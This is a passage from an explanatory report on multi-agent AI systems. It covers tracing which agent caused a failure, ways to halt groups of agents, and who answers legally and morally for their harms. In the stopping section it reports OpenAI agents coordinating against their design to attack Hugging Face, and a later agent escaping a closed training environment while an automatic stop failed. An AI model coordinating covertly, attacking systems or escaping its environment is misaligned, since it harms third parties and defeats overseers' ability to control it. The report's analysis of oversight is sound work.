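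The researchers then had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, do the same job in three ways. These are averages over both kinds of groups, with and without access to the correct answer to the question:

| Method | What the model receives | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|---|
| All at once | The whole log | 53.5% | 8.7% |
| Step by step | One more step at a time, until it finds a mistake | 32.1% | 14.2% |
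| Binary search | The log, then the half it suspects, and so on | 40.5% | 13.6% |
| Random choice | Nothing | 20.6% | 11.6% |

The method that was best at identifying the faulty agent was the worst at identifying the faulty step, where it did worse than chance. There are far fewer agents than steps, and the whole log helps a model compare the agents, but a long log makes it hard to find a particular entry. Naming the agent can also be less informative than it seems. In Magentic-One, the web-browsing agent made more decisive errors than any other, so a method could score fairly well by naming it often.

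### The best results of 2026

Later methods and models have improved considerably on these figures.

| Method | Short runs: agent | Short runs: step | Long runs: agent | Long runs: step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best of the three 2025 methods, without the correct answer | 51.1% | 16.6% | 53.4% | 8.8% |
| Tracing how errors spread | 66.7% | 50.0% | 74.1% | 32.8% |
| Best of five 2026 models, asked directly | 66.7% | 52.4% | 82.1% | 39.3% |

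The second row comes from *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026). The paper's program maps which steps used information from which others and traces the error back from the final failure. It then has a language model estimate whether repairing each of up to four candidate steps would have prevented the failure.

For the last row, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, asked models such as GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 directly. No single model was best in every column. The percentages fit a test of 63 short and 28 long runs, so the best result for long runs is probably 11 out of 28. Newer models may do better. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues report 57.7% for AgentForesight on the same benchmark, but this is not comparable because it fits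 15 out of 26 and no whole number out of 184.

Zheng and colleagues also found that small models' internal activity contained more information about the faulty step than their answers did. One model identified the faulty step in at most 14% of short runs, while a simple classifier using its internal activity found it in 48%, so part of the remaining gap may be easy to close.

Finding the faulty step also involves checking how agents use information. *BLADE* (Guo, Long and Zhang, 2026) describes a run in which a program correctly found that Braintree and Honolulu were the two birthplaces of American presidents farthest apart. The next agent misread this as Honolulu and Quincy, and the mistake went into the final answer. A monitor that tracks where data comes from, like the one that followed the contents of report.csv, would trace the answer to its source but would not show that an agent had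 misread that source. *BLADE* therefore checks whether each receiving agent used its source correctly. Across 1,228 failed runs, this method identified the faulty step 2.2 to 11.1 percentage points more often than reading the whole log at once.

More complete records help at least as much. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, collected 220 failed runs with complete records, including each agent's inputs and the design of the group. A language-model agent that searched these records found the faulty step in 30% of cases, but in only 17% when it had just the agents' outputs. They estimate that even developers could not reliably attribute at least 21% of the failures in the Who&When benchmark, because it leaves out the agents' inputs.

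More agents also seem to make the task harder. A larger successor, Who&When Pro, contains 12,326 runs that failed because researchers had inserted an error. *CoEvo-RSI* (2026) leaves out Who&When Pro's single-agent runs because models already attribute nearly all of those failures correctly.

### When no single step is decisive

The definition assumes that one correction would have made the run succeed. Suppose the drafting agent writes 50 mg instead of 5 mg, and the dispensing agent independently picks a solution ten times too strong. Either error alone is enough for a tenfold overdose, so correcting only one would still leave the patient in danger. Neither error is therefore decisive under this definition, although both are serious. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) discusses how this pattern, called overdetermination, defeats any test of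 the form "but for this step, the harm would not have happened".

One can avoid this result by assuming that later steps also go right once the first error is corrected, and Zhang, Yin and colleagues' formal definition adjusts later actions in this way. The drafting agent's error then becomes decisive, but the dispensing agent's error is no longer counted, so the hospital would leave a dangerous fault in place.

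In other failures, such as the strike vote among 99 agents, correcting any one agent changes nothing. When no single correction removes a failure entirely, *DCFA* (2026) proposes choosing the one that reduces it most. That works if some errors matter more than others, but in this vote no single correction reduces the failure at all. The fault is in the voting rule, which is not a step in the record.

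The opposite problem arises when a failure requires two errors. In order 71, the drafting agent wrote the wrong dose and Checker B missed it. Correcting either error would have prevented the overdose, so each agent seems fully responsible. Choosing the earliest error identifies the drafting agent. Chen, Wang and colleagues instead choose the step where a later agent fails to catch a mistake it had a duty to catch, which identifies Checker B. Two sound methods can therefore identify different agents from the same record.

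*Causal Agent Replay* (2026) suggests dividing responsibility with the Shapley value, a method from game theory that averages how much each error adds to the failure over every order in which the errors could be introduced. If the overdose needs both errors, each adds everything when it comes second and nothing when it comes first, so each gets half. But the shares are the same if either error is enough:

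| | Correct only the first error | Correct only the second error | Correct both | Shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The failure needs both errors | Success | Success | Success | ½ and ½ |
| Either error is enough | Failure | Failure | Success | ½ and ½ |

The shares are a reasonable way to divide blame between two errors, but the hospital cannot tell from them whether it has to repair one agent or both.

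### What a reviewer can learn

A reviewer who relied on the best 2026 result for long runs would still look at the wrong step about three times in five. Some of these misses may be defensible, since people disagree too. The three experts who labelled Who&When were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) argues that tools should offer several plausible explanations with reasons, which seems more honest than giving a single answer.

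A reviewer can reasonably treat the tool's answer as a place to start reading, then examine the suggested step and its inputs, correct the step, and run the group again. A successful rerun supports the diagnosis but does not prove it. *Causal Agent Replay* warns that rerunning from an early, irrelevant step also gives every later step a new chance to go right. Chen, Wang and colleagues' automated version of such reruns raised accuracy only from 30.3% to 33.3%.

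The tools are more useful for finding patterns across many failures. All three 2025 methods correctly identified which Magentic-One agent failed most often, despite their poor results on individual runs. The hospital could use such a result to decide which agent to improve first, but holding a supplier responsible for one overdose on the same evidence would be unfair. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* recommends that people keep control of attribution when it has consequences. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* advises deciding in advance which roles or owners are accountable, so that accountability does not depend on finding one decisive agent.

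### Agents with different owners

Suppose the hospital buys Checker B as a service from another company. The hospital's logs use the order number, 71, while the company's logs use its own request numbers and may omit the order's version. *Toward a Safe Internet of Agents* (2025) contrasts closed groups, whose developer owns all the logs, with open networks, where nobody has a complete view. It proposes that every request carry a verifiable identity, so that investigators can trace even a long chain of delegation to whoever started it.

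A request number that both companies record would help even more directly. *ExecWeave* (2026), a system that combines records from different layers of software, treats an exact shared identifier as proof that two entries belong to the same request. Without one, it can only infer a weaker link. In the overdose case, a shared request number and version would show that the two checkers had approved different orders. The companies would also have to agree on which inputs and duties to log, because the number and version would not reveal whether Checker B received the patient's current record or had a duty to question the dose.

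Existing standards cover parts of this. *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) describes OpenTelemetry's conventions, which provide a common format for reporting model calls, agents' actions and tool use. It also describes PROV-AGENT, which extends a web standard for recording where data came from. However, Duraphe's *The accountability gap in the standard powering enterprise AI agents* reports that the Model Context Protocol, the most common way to connect agents to a company's data, has no built-in standard for tracing or logging. Many companies may discover this only when they investigate an incident.

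If the logs are lost, the agents' text may still contain some evidence. *When Only the Final Text Survives* (2026) presents a method that hides a statistical signal in each agent's words, which an auditor can later use to identify which agent wrote each part. All the agents have to take part, and heavy rewriting gradually removes the signal. An auditor could use the method to show that Checker B wrote an approval, but not what Checker B had read.

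Standards bodies are working on identifiers. NIST, the American standards institute, has published Booth's *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026). At its San Francisco meeting, the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops technical standards for the internet, held a session on tracing delegation between agents. Flanagan's *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* (2026) reports on that meeting and asks what such identifiers would mean for the people on whose behalf agents act. The hospital's case shows that this question is difficult, because the inputs an investigator most needs are patients' weights, test results and prescriptions, and a log that follows them between companies would give more people access to them.

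## Stopping a group of agents

A hospital can use an execution record to find where a wrong dose began, but somebody has to stop the agents first, because they may still be processing other patients' orders.

A stop has four stages. A monitor or a person notices the problem (detection), and someone judges it serious enough to halt the group (decision). The command then has to reach every member (spread), and each member has to end up in a condition in which it does no further harm (a safe rest state). Until the command arrives, the agents keep working:

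actions taken before the stop = agents × actions per minute × total delay

Suppose 1,000 agents each take 2 actions a minute, and stopping them takes 30 minutes: 10 to detect the problem, 15 to decide and 5 for the command to spread. The group would take 1,000 × 2 × 30 = 60,000 actions before it stopped, while a single agent would take 60. Spreading the command instantly would prevent only 10,000 of the group's actions, while deciding instantly would prevent 30,000. The 60,000 estimate is too high if agents stop one after another during the last five minutes, and too low if they can start further agents.

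### Why groups are hard to stop

Verbruggen notes that armies like swarms partly because the other members take over when one fails. This makes a swarm harder to stop by removing its members. Verbruggen also reports that, in most situations, operators cannot expect reliable communication with every member. If a stop command has a 99% chance of reaching each of 1,000 agents, about 10 will miss it. Those 10 continue to take 1,200 actions an hour between them, and possibly more if they pick up the tasks that the others have dropped. Repeating the command helps if they missed it by chance, but not if an obstacle such as a hill still blocks the signal to all of them.

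Stan (2026), in *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online*, reports that experts doubt a single switch could shut down a large AI model. Such models run in data centres around the world, built to have no single point of failure, and the company that made a model may not control all the data centres that run it.

Even a command that gets through may not work as intended. Verbruggen cites researchers who think it could be difficult to abort a mission once a swarm has begun to act dangerously. Because of neglect benevolence, a badly timed command can also make things worse.

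A partial stop can also leave work dangerously half-finished. Suppose the hospital's agents are switching a patient from one blood thinner to another, and one agent cancels the old order before a second agent writes the new one. A stop between these steps leaves the patient with no blood thinner and at risk of a clot. If the agents write the new order first, a stop may leave the patient on both medicines and at risk of bleeding. Software can prevent this by making both changes together or not at all, as banks do with transfers between accounts. But software can't undo a dose a nurse has already given, so the pharmacist would still need a list of everything the agents had begun.

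Drones that are told to stop still have to do something physical. Hovering uses up the battery, landing may put a drone in a road, and a hundred drones that all fly home at once may get in each other's way. Designers have to choose beforehand what the drones will do, and the right choice may depend on where the drones are when the command arrives.

### Limits that need no stop command

Authority that lapses unless someone renews it is one safeguard that does not depend on a command reaching every agent. An agent might receive permission to issue orders for five minutes at a time, and the pharmacy's software would reject any order from an agent whose permission had run out. The hospital could then stop the group by no longer renewing permissions.

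If the renewals are evenly spread, the average agent has 2.5 minutes left at that point, so 1,000 agents would take about 5,000 more actions, and never more than 10,000. This is no faster than the stop command in the earlier example, but it also works on agents that have lost contact. But any broken link also stops useful work. An enemy could ground a swarm by jamming it, and a failed server could halt a hospital's prescriptions.

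It also matters who renews the permission. One person can't renew 1,000 permissions every five minutes, which would be 12,000 an hour. If a program renews them without checking anything, they lapse only when the program breaks or someone switches it off. A reasonable compromise is for the program to renew individual permissions while a person renews the whole group's authority, perhaps once an hour.

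Another safeguard is a limit on what the whole group may spend or do. Suppose each of 1,000 agents occasionally needs to spend $50 in an hour, but together they usually spend $2,000 an hour. Individual limits of $50 an hour would let the group spend $50,000 an hour. A group limit of $3,000 an hour leaves room for busy periods and caps the hourly loss even before anyone notices a problem.

A group limit is reliable only if all payments pass through one account. Agents that keep their own count can exceed the limit when they lose contact with one another, as with the drones that counted attacks by radio. One faulty agent can also use up the whole allowance. And a limit does not detect harmful actions that stay within the normal total.

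An automatic pause halts the group when a measurement monitored by a program crosses a threshold, without waiting for a person to decide. The trigger is a warning sign rather than a total.

### The Flash Crash

Stock and futures exchanges have long used such pauses, and one worked on 6 May 2010, during what became known as the Flash Crash. Two US regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), investigated the crash together and released their findings on 30 September 2010 in the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*.

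Share prices had already fallen that day amid worries about European debt. At 2:32 p.m., a mutual fund firm started a program to sell $4.1 billion of E-Mini contracts, futures that track the S&P 500 share index. According to Kiplinger's *Lessons from the May 6 Flash Crash*, the official report found that this set off many other trading strategies, including those of high-frequency traders, market makers and ordinary investors. Major indices that were already down over 4% lost another 5–6% within minutes, according to the report's summary, quoted by TraderPlanet.

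The firm's program accounted for only part of the selling. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* gives the report's figures for the 13 minutes up to 2:45. The firm sold about 35,000 contracts. All "fundamental" sellers together, meaning those who wanted to reduce their holdings rather than trade in and out, sold a net 80,000, while the corresponding buyers bought only 50,000.

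At 2:45:28, an automatic safeguard at the CME exchange paused E-Mini trading for five seconds. Selling pressure then eased, buyers returned and prices stabilised. CME Group testified that the price rose from about 1,057 to 1,097 in the next three minutes. The firm's program kept selling until 2:51, even as prices rose, so the pause halted the fall without stopping the program that had set it off. According to the regulators, whose explanation is reprinted on the blog Misunderstood Finance (2010), a pause gives traders time to reassess their strategies and lets programs reset their parameters.

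This was a single event, and prices might have turned at that moment anyway, but the timing makes the explanation credible. The pause also covered only one market, and a second crisis, in individual shares, was beginning at about the same time. The SEC responded to this before the report came out. CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010) describes rules, approved that June, that halt trading in a share for five minutes if its price moves 10% within five minutes.

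The current rules, described in FINRA's *Guardrails for Market Volatility*, set a band around each share's average price over the previous five minutes. If the price reaches the edge of the band and generally stays there for 15 seconds, trading in that share pauses for five minutes. According to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*, an official advisory committee thought the five-second pause had worked well but might be too short after a major news event.

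Markets are well suited to automatic pauses. Every E-Mini order went through one exchange, so CME could halt all the traders at once without sending a command to any of them. A computer can also continuously check the price, which is a single number, but it would have no similar number for detecting that a team of agents was prescribing the wrong medicine. A market can also stop safely for five seconds, unlike a drone in mid-air.

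The traders also had different owners, aims and information. According to CME's response to the report, quoted in Misunderstood Finance, they could enter, change or cancel orders during the pause. Some evidently decided that prices were low enough to buy. A thousand copies of one language model might repeat the same mistake after a pause.

### The OpenAI incident of 2026

In July 2026, about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to work separately coordinated with one another, and about 700 of them joined an attack on another company, Hugging Face, according to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026). The agents were taking a cybersecurity test. OpenAI's technical report on the incident gives these dates for the human response:

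| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 27 June | A monitoring tool alerted OpenAI. Responders traced the activity to the test, and the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it |
| 5 July | A second alert followed an outage. Staff took the affected system offline and began repairs |
| 7 July | Cybersecurity tests resumed |
| 11–13 July | The agents broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems |
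| 19 July | Another alert led staff to start stopping the test runs |
| 20 July | Staff found evidence linking the agents to the attack, and blocked the test from running at all |
| 23 July | Staff reported that they had shut down all work with the family of internal models mainly responsible |
| 29 July | Staff shut down one more version, which they had since discovered |

The report gives no further reason for the advice on 27 June, but it says that the leaders who handled the July outage did not realise how significant the communication between agents was, although another team had noticed warning signs in late May. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) notes that OpenAI did not learn of the attack until a week after it happened.

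The first alert therefore came 22 days before staff began the final stop. A faster switch would not have helped during that time, because nobody had decided to use one. Stopping the test on 27 June might not have prevented the attack, since staff could have restarted it without understanding the problem, much as they resumed testing on 7 July. Once staff decided to stop, they took another ten days to find and shut down the last version.

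OpenAI has since changed how it makes these decisions. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) promises clearer rules on when staff must escalate a concern, which teams must respond, and who can stop a run or approve restarting it. After the most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, so uncertainty is now a reason to stop, as it is with authority that lapses. OpenAI is also working on software that ends a test if nobody answers an alert, and training agents to stop safely when a task is broken or impossible.

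OpenAI says that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the attack. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because OpenAI improved the monitor using hindsight from the incident. Staff also received an alert on 27 June and did not stop the test.

The changes soon proved insufficient. On 20 September, a single agent reached the internet from a closed training environment. According to Stan, an alert went off about 12 minutes after the agent's first successful query, and a member of staff acknowledged it three minutes later. The run should then have stopped automatically but did not, and staff ended it by hand about two and a half hours after the alert. If the 30-minute rule applied, staff exceeded it by about two hours. From the first successful query to the end of the run, about 162 minutes, a group of 1,000 agents each taking two actions a minute would have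 taken about 324,000 actions.

OpenAI then paused all training, testing and tool use of its most capable models. *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026) attributes the pause to the failure of the security upgrades that followed the July attack.

### Automatic stops and human decisions

The main argument for automatic stopping is speed. No committee could have met within the five seconds of the E-Mini pause, and OpenAI's staff took hours or weeks. The main argument against it is that alarms are often false. An automatic stop is worthwhile if

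p × H > (1 − p) × F

where p is the probability that an alarm is genuine, H is the harm the group would do while a person decides, and F is the cost of a needless stop. With the 15 genuine and 23 false alarms estimated for AgentForesight in normal use, p is 15/38, or 39%, and automatic stopping makes sense if H is more than about 1.5 times F. A training run easily meets this condition, since a short pause costs little. A ship under missile attack may not, because a needless stop could sink it.

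A larger group of agents can do more harm while a person decides whether to stop it, but stopping it interrupts more work, and false alarms are more frequent. If each agent's monitor raises one false alarm per 1,000 hours and any alarm halts the whole group, a group of 1,000 agents will stop needlessly about once an hour. The designer could instead pause only the agent whose monitor raised the alarm, and halt the group when several alarms coincide. This would reduce needless stops, but it would be slow to catch harm to which each agent contributes only a little.

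Automatic rules also lack judgement. They react to what their designers chose to measure and cannot distinguish a dangerous pattern from an unusually busy day. People can make that distinction, but not reliably, as the advice on 27 June shows. They may also use their judgement less if they expect a machine to act. On 20 September, OpenAI expected the run to stop by itself, which may have made staff slower to intervene.

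The most promising arrangement is for software to pause the group and a person to decide whether to restart it. This gives the person time to think while the agents do no further harm. It only works if the paused state is safe and the person does not start approving every restart out of habit because most pauses were false alarms. The person also depends on what the software reports. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a system with four automated layers of monitoring and investigation, followed by a human response.

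American politicians have mostly argued about who should control a kill switch. Stan describes a bill by Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran that would let the secretary of homeland security order a dangerous system to slow down or shut down. Senator John Kennedy's bill would leave the switch with the companies, but Senator Rand Paul blocked it in September. On 18 September, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed an order directing officials to advance a kill switch for the most capable models and to check regularly that it works. The regular checks may be the most useful part of the order, because OpenAI's automatic stop failed two days later.

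## Which people answer for the outcome

Patients, relatives and courts want to know who will answer for what a group of agents did before staff stopped it. The execution record may show them which agent took the faulty step. But an agent cannot compensate a patient or stand trial, so they also have to identify the people and organisations behind it.

### Cause, blame, explanation and payment

The word "responsible" covers several different things. In order 71, the drafting agent changed a dose of morphine from 5 mg to 50 mg, and Checker B missed the mistake. Four questions about this overdose have different answers:

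| Question | What the answer depends on | In order 71 |
|---|---|---|
| Who or what caused it? | Whether the harm depended on the act | The drafting agent's edit and Checker B's approval |
| Who is to blame? | Whether a person acted wrongly and could have done better | Perhaps whoever let old approvals stand after an order changed |
| Who has to explain it? | Who has a duty to answer to the patient or the public | The pharmacist in charge and the hospital |
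| Who has to pay? | Law, contracts and insurance | The hospital or its insurer, which may recover some of the money from a supplier |

Only the answer to the first question includes agents. The pharmacist may owe the patient's family an explanation without being to blame, and the hospital may have to pay even if nobody did anything wrong. Tracing is the condition that an outcome leads back to a person who understood the system and their own role. It mostly concerns the second and third questions.

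Longo summarises a scheme by Santoni de Sio and the philosopher Giulio Mecacci that distinguishes four kinds of responsibility gap. There may be nobody who deserves blame, nobody who can explain why a decision came about, no public body that gives citizens an explanation, or nobody who was aware, able or motivated enough to prevent the harm. Even a large insurance payment does not close any of these gaps.

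### Many hands

Finding the person responsible for an outcome was hard long before AI. In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, Thompson (1980) described the "problem of many hands" in government, where so many officials contribute to decisions, in so many ways, that it is hard to hold any of them morally responsible.

Thompson (2017), in *Designing Responsibility*, argues that investigators could go much further in holding individuals responsible than they usually try to. On the standard view, a person is responsible for an outcome if they helped to cause it and did not act in ignorance or under compulsion. People in organisations often reply that if they hadn't done it, someone else would have. But if this excused one of them, it would excuse them all, and nobody would be responsible.

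Philosophers have revised the test for causes to handle cases where no single contribution made a difference. List (2019), in *Group Responsibility*, discusses a version in which a contribution counts if it is a necessary part of some set of conditions sufficient for the result. Suppose a hospital's 99 senior doctors vote 66 to 33 to let agents release morphine without a pharmacist. No single vote made a difference, since the proposal would also have passed with 65. But 50 votes are enough to pass it, and each supporter belongs to some group of 50 supporters that would fall short without them, so all 66 count as contributors.

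Ignorance excuses people only if it is neither deliberate nor negligent. According to Thompson, an executive can be responsible for a subordinate's mistake without having foreseen that specific mistake, as long as they should have known that mistakes of that kind were likely. A manager who had never heard of version numbers could still be to blame for connecting four agents without asking what happens when an order changes.

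Even so, Thompson concedes that the harm is often out of proportion to the individuals' combined wrongdoing. The remedy is to appoint people in advance to monitor and correct the organisation's structure. If they neglect this duty, they are clearly to blame for the next disaster, however many people contributed to it. Overseers need both independence and inside knowledge, which are hard to combine because much of that knowledge comes from colleagues they may come to depend on.

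Thompson also warns against investigations that leave individuals out. The commission on the attacks of 11 September 2001 chose not to blame individuals, and one of its chairs later said that personal accountability would have been "a total dead end". Thompson considers such a report a poor guide for later decision-makers.

Groups of agents make the problem worse by replacing people with programs. If four members of staff had handled order 71, each could have noticed the change, refused to continue and explained their part afterwards. With four agents, the nearest people are the managers who bought them, the engineers who connected them and the pharmacist in charge, some of whom may work for other companies. Thompson's overseers need an organisation that can appoint them and act on their advice, and agents from different companies may not share one.

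### The responsibility gap

In the problem of many hands, many people each had a little control over the outcome. *The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) describes cases in which nobody had enough control to be held responsible. Traditionally, a machine's manufacturer transfers control to the operator through the operating manual. The manual describes what the machine will do, so an operator who follows it accepts responsibility for the consequences. If the machine does something else, the manufacturer is responsible.

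This arrangement fails when a machine changes its own rules during use. Matthias imagines a lift system that learns a building's traffic patterns and one day leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, so they miss an important meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the system had adjusted itself since the sale. The failure is not simply a defect either, because a system that learns by trial and error has to make some errors.

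In a group, a responsibility gap can arise even if no machine learns anything. The two robots that block each other in a corridor both behave exactly as their manuals describe, and the operator has followed both manuals, but neither manual covers the combination. With two robots, the failure can convincingly be called ordinary negligence, because the operator should have tested them together. That argument is much weaker for twenty robots, which have too many combined states for anyone to test.

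Sparrow (2007), in a paper also called *Killer Robots*, applies the problem to war. An autonomous aircraft deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons, and it has reasons for doing so, such as the cost of guarding prisoners. Sparrow considers three candidates for the blame:

- **The programmers** may have warned the buyers about this risk. And if the machine is truly autonomous, blaming them is like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.
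- **The commanding officer** did not control the decision if the machine really chose its own targets.
- **The machine** could be responsible only if people could punish it, which would require it to suffer in a way that people find morally compelling.

With a group, it may also be unclear what the decision was. If the bombing resulted from how ten aircraft divided up an area, perhaps none of them chose to attack people who were surrendering, and a different team may have programmed each one.

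### Refusing to use such systems

Sparrow concludes that it is wrong to use a weapon if it is typically impossible to hold anyone responsible for the deaths it causes. People owe it to their enemies, at the very least, that someone accepts responsibility for killing them, and grieving relatives are entitled to know who did it and why. A weapon that regularly causes deaths for which nobody is responsible is different from the accidents of this kind that happen in every war. Human approval would not fully solve the problem, because a pilot who relies on an AI system to tell friend from foe may approve an attack because of a mistake they could not detect.

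This argument is persuasive for lethal swarms that nobody can predict, but it depends on a strong notion of autonomy. Sparrow accepts that if "autonomous" only means unpredictable, the officer is responsible for the machine's mistakes, just as an officer who orders long-range artillery fire is responsible for shells that land off target. Present systems may be autonomous only in this weaker sense. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* goes further, arguing that autonomous systems need not create a responsibility gap, and that such a gap would not necessarily be a problem.

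The case for a ban is also weaker outside war. One of Matthias's examples is a program that diagnoses lung cancer in rural areas without an experienced pathologist. Its designers accepted more false alarms to miss fewer cancers. A false alarm can do serious harm for which nobody is to blame, but banning the program would leave patients there without a diagnosis. They might reasonably prefer to keep the program, despite the responsibility gap, and have a fund compensate the people it harms.

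### Making commanders and deployers answer

A simpler answer is that whoever deploys the agents is responsible for what they do. These people chose to take the risk and could have set tighter limits or decided not to deploy the agents. As Castellanos-Jankiewicz notes, some defenders of existing law take this view of autonomous weapons. Holding commanders responsible also gives them a strong motive to find out what a system does before they use it.

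This works best when the deployer could foresee roughly what would happen. The commander of the ten drones knew that some farm lorries look like rocket launchers, and accepted that risk by choosing the area. It is harder to defend when nobody can find out what the drones did. Castellanos-Jankiewicz points out that once jamming cuts the link to a drone behind enemy lines, no one can verify what it saw or targeted, even after the strike.

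A senior officer could address this by agreeing in advance to answer for whatever the drones do. Relatives would then at least know who is answerable. But the officer might accept blame without deserving it, and Thompson warns about people who "take responsibility" without suffering consequences.

The wrong person may also end up answering for the outcome. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) analyses several well-known accidents involving automated systems and how the media covered them. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. EPIC, an organisation for ethnographers in business, explains that Elish's moral crumple zone protects the technological system "at the expense of the nearest human operator", who takes the blame.

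Suppose order 71 had been one of the 300 that the overloaded pharmacist had to confirm in an hour, and the screen had shown two approvals. The execution record would contain the pharmacist's click, but not the managers' decision that one pharmacist was enough. An investigator who relied on the record would find the pharmacist first and might look no further. Adding agents makes this more likely, because the system can fail in more ways while the number of people near it stays the same.

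Longo cites four requirements for effective oversight: the power to change the outcome, access to the relevant information, self-control and fitting intentions. The pharmacist lacked the relevant information. Longo suggests dividing responsibility by role. Engineers would answer for whether the screen shows uncertainty, operators for when they intervene, commanders for the mission's aims and acceptable risks, and the organisation for training and procedures. Reviewers should also distinguish between operators who were overloaded, those who broke a rule and those who reasonably disagreed with it. An operator who had enough time and information but ignored a clear warning is still responsible.

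### Command responsibility

Criminal law already has a way to hold military leaders responsible for what others do. The ICRC describes command responsibility as a superior's liability for failing to act when under a duty to do so. Article 28 of the *Rome Statute*, the treaty that established the International Criminal Court, sets out when a military commander is guilty:

1. Forces under the commander's effective control commit a crime that the court can try, as a result of the commander's failure to control them properly.
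2. The commander knew, or should have known in the circumstances, that the forces were committing the crime or were about to.
3. The commander failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures to prevent or repress it, or to refer it to the authorities for investigation.

For civilian superiors, the Statute replaces "should have known" with a stricter test, which requires that the superior knew of the crimes or consciously disregarded information that clearly indicated them. A company manager is therefore harder to convict than a military officer.

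Much of this could apply to machines. The commander of the ten drones has effective control over them, at least until the enemy jams the link. Test results could show what the commander should have known. The commander could prevent harm by tightening the limits or recalling the drones, but punishing a drone would achieve nothing.

The first condition is the obstacle, because it requires the forces to have committed a crime. War crimes generally require intent and knowledge, and the court tries only human beings. A drone that mistakes a farm lorry for a launcher has not committed a crime, so there is no subordinate's crime for its commander to answer for. The entry *duty of commanders* in an online guide to humanitarian law likewise describes duties to control members of the armed forces and "other persons".

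Some commanders can still be criminally liable. If officers launch drones that they know will hit civilians, they commit the crime, and Article 28 can apply to the superior who let them. A commander who orders such a launch is directly responsible. The difficult case is a commander who should have known that the drones were likely to hit civilians but did not intend them to. Castellanos-Jankiewicz thinks prosecution is unlikely if a system kills unforeseeably while nobody can observe it, because international criminal law requires intent tied to a specific attack.

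States could close part of this gap with a new offence that keeps the "should have known" standard but applies to unlawful attacks by weapons under a commander's control. They would then have to decide how closely the commander's failure must be connected to the harm. Lawyers already disagree about whether Article 28 requires proof of causation. A commenter on the ICC Forum, a website for debates about the court, argues that it should not. Prosecutors would often fail if they had to prove that one omission caused a swarm's attack, because it is hard to find a decisive step even in the complete log of a group of language-model agents.

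### Making the organisation answer

In 1987, the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* sank in the English Channel on its way from Zeebrugge to Dover, and almost two hundred people died. The inquiry found that the company was extremely sloppy about safety at every level. But the courts held nobody responsible in proportion to the disaster, because the law focused on individual guilt and the fault was spread throughout the company.

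List, building on earlier work with Philip Pettit, argues that the company itself should have been a candidate. An organisation is fit to be held responsible if it meets three conditions:

- It is a moral agent, which means that it can make judgments about right and wrong and act on them.
- It has the information it needs to assess its choices, or reasonable access to it.
- It has the freedom and control to choose.

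A company with an ethics committee, a safety department and a board can meet all three conditions for responsibility, but a crowd of pedestrians cannot, so if an unforeseeable stampede injures people, there may be nobody to hold responsible. List's best argument is that a group can act on a judgment that few or none of its members share, as in the discursive dilemma. Blaming the members for such a decision attributes to them a view that most of them didn't hold, whereas the organisation chose the procedure that led to it.

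On this view, the hospital should answer for its agents. That works well for order 71, because the hospital chose the agents, connected them and could have had them tested together. It works less well for agents with different owners that meet on an open network. They resemble the pedestrians more than the ferry company, and perhaps no organisation chose how they would interact.

A group of agents might become a group agent, since List sees no reason in principle why sophisticated robots could not meet the three conditions. But a group of programs has no money to pay a fine and no reputation to lose unless people give it some. List (2021) suggests that regulators should allow autonomous AI in high-stakes settings only if it can function as a moral agent or if someone has agreed to take over its liability. *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability* replies that the first option is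 too demanding for current technology. It argues that the second works only by applying rules about group responsibility that hold anyway, so AI needs no special rule. Even so, an agreement made in advance would save regulators a long argument about which of several companies has to pay.

List would also require powerful organisations to show that they are fit to be held responsible before getting a licence. On this view, a ferry company that could not show this should never have been allowed to run ferries. The same rule would stop a hospital from using a team of agents until it had named the people who could explain and change the team's behaviour.

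Strict liability can avoid the debate about moral agency by making organisations pay for harm regardless of fault. It already applies to the operators of nuclear plants in some countries. Suppose a safeguard that cancels outdated approvals costs a hospital $20,000 a year and reduces the annual chance of a fatal overdose from 3% to 1%. If each death leads to a claim of $2 million, the safeguard reduces claims by an average of 0.02 × $2,000,000 = $40,000 a year. A hospital that has to pay every claim therefore has a reason to buy the safeguard, and no court has to decide whether omitting it was negligent.

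Holding only the organisation responsible fails to distinguish between the people inside it. Thompson points out that its members then either all share the blame equally or are all excused. A fine may fall on taxpayers or patients while the manager who ignored the warnings keeps the same job. List agrees that individuals can still be responsible for what they did as managers, directors or designers, so the organisation should be held responsible in addition to them.

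### Making the whole network answer

*Faultless responsibility* (Floridi, 2016) starts from harms that arise when individually morally neutral actions combine. Alice and Bob may each intend to do something different, and their actions may together cause a disaster that neither intended. If responsibility depends only on intentions, nobody is responsible for that disaster.

Floridi proposes to start from the damage and work backwards:

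1. Identify the harmful result.
2. Identify the network of people, programs and organisations whose actions caused it.
3. Treat every member as fully responsible by default, unless a member can show that it was not involved.
4. Change the members' behaviour, and repeat until the result is acceptable.

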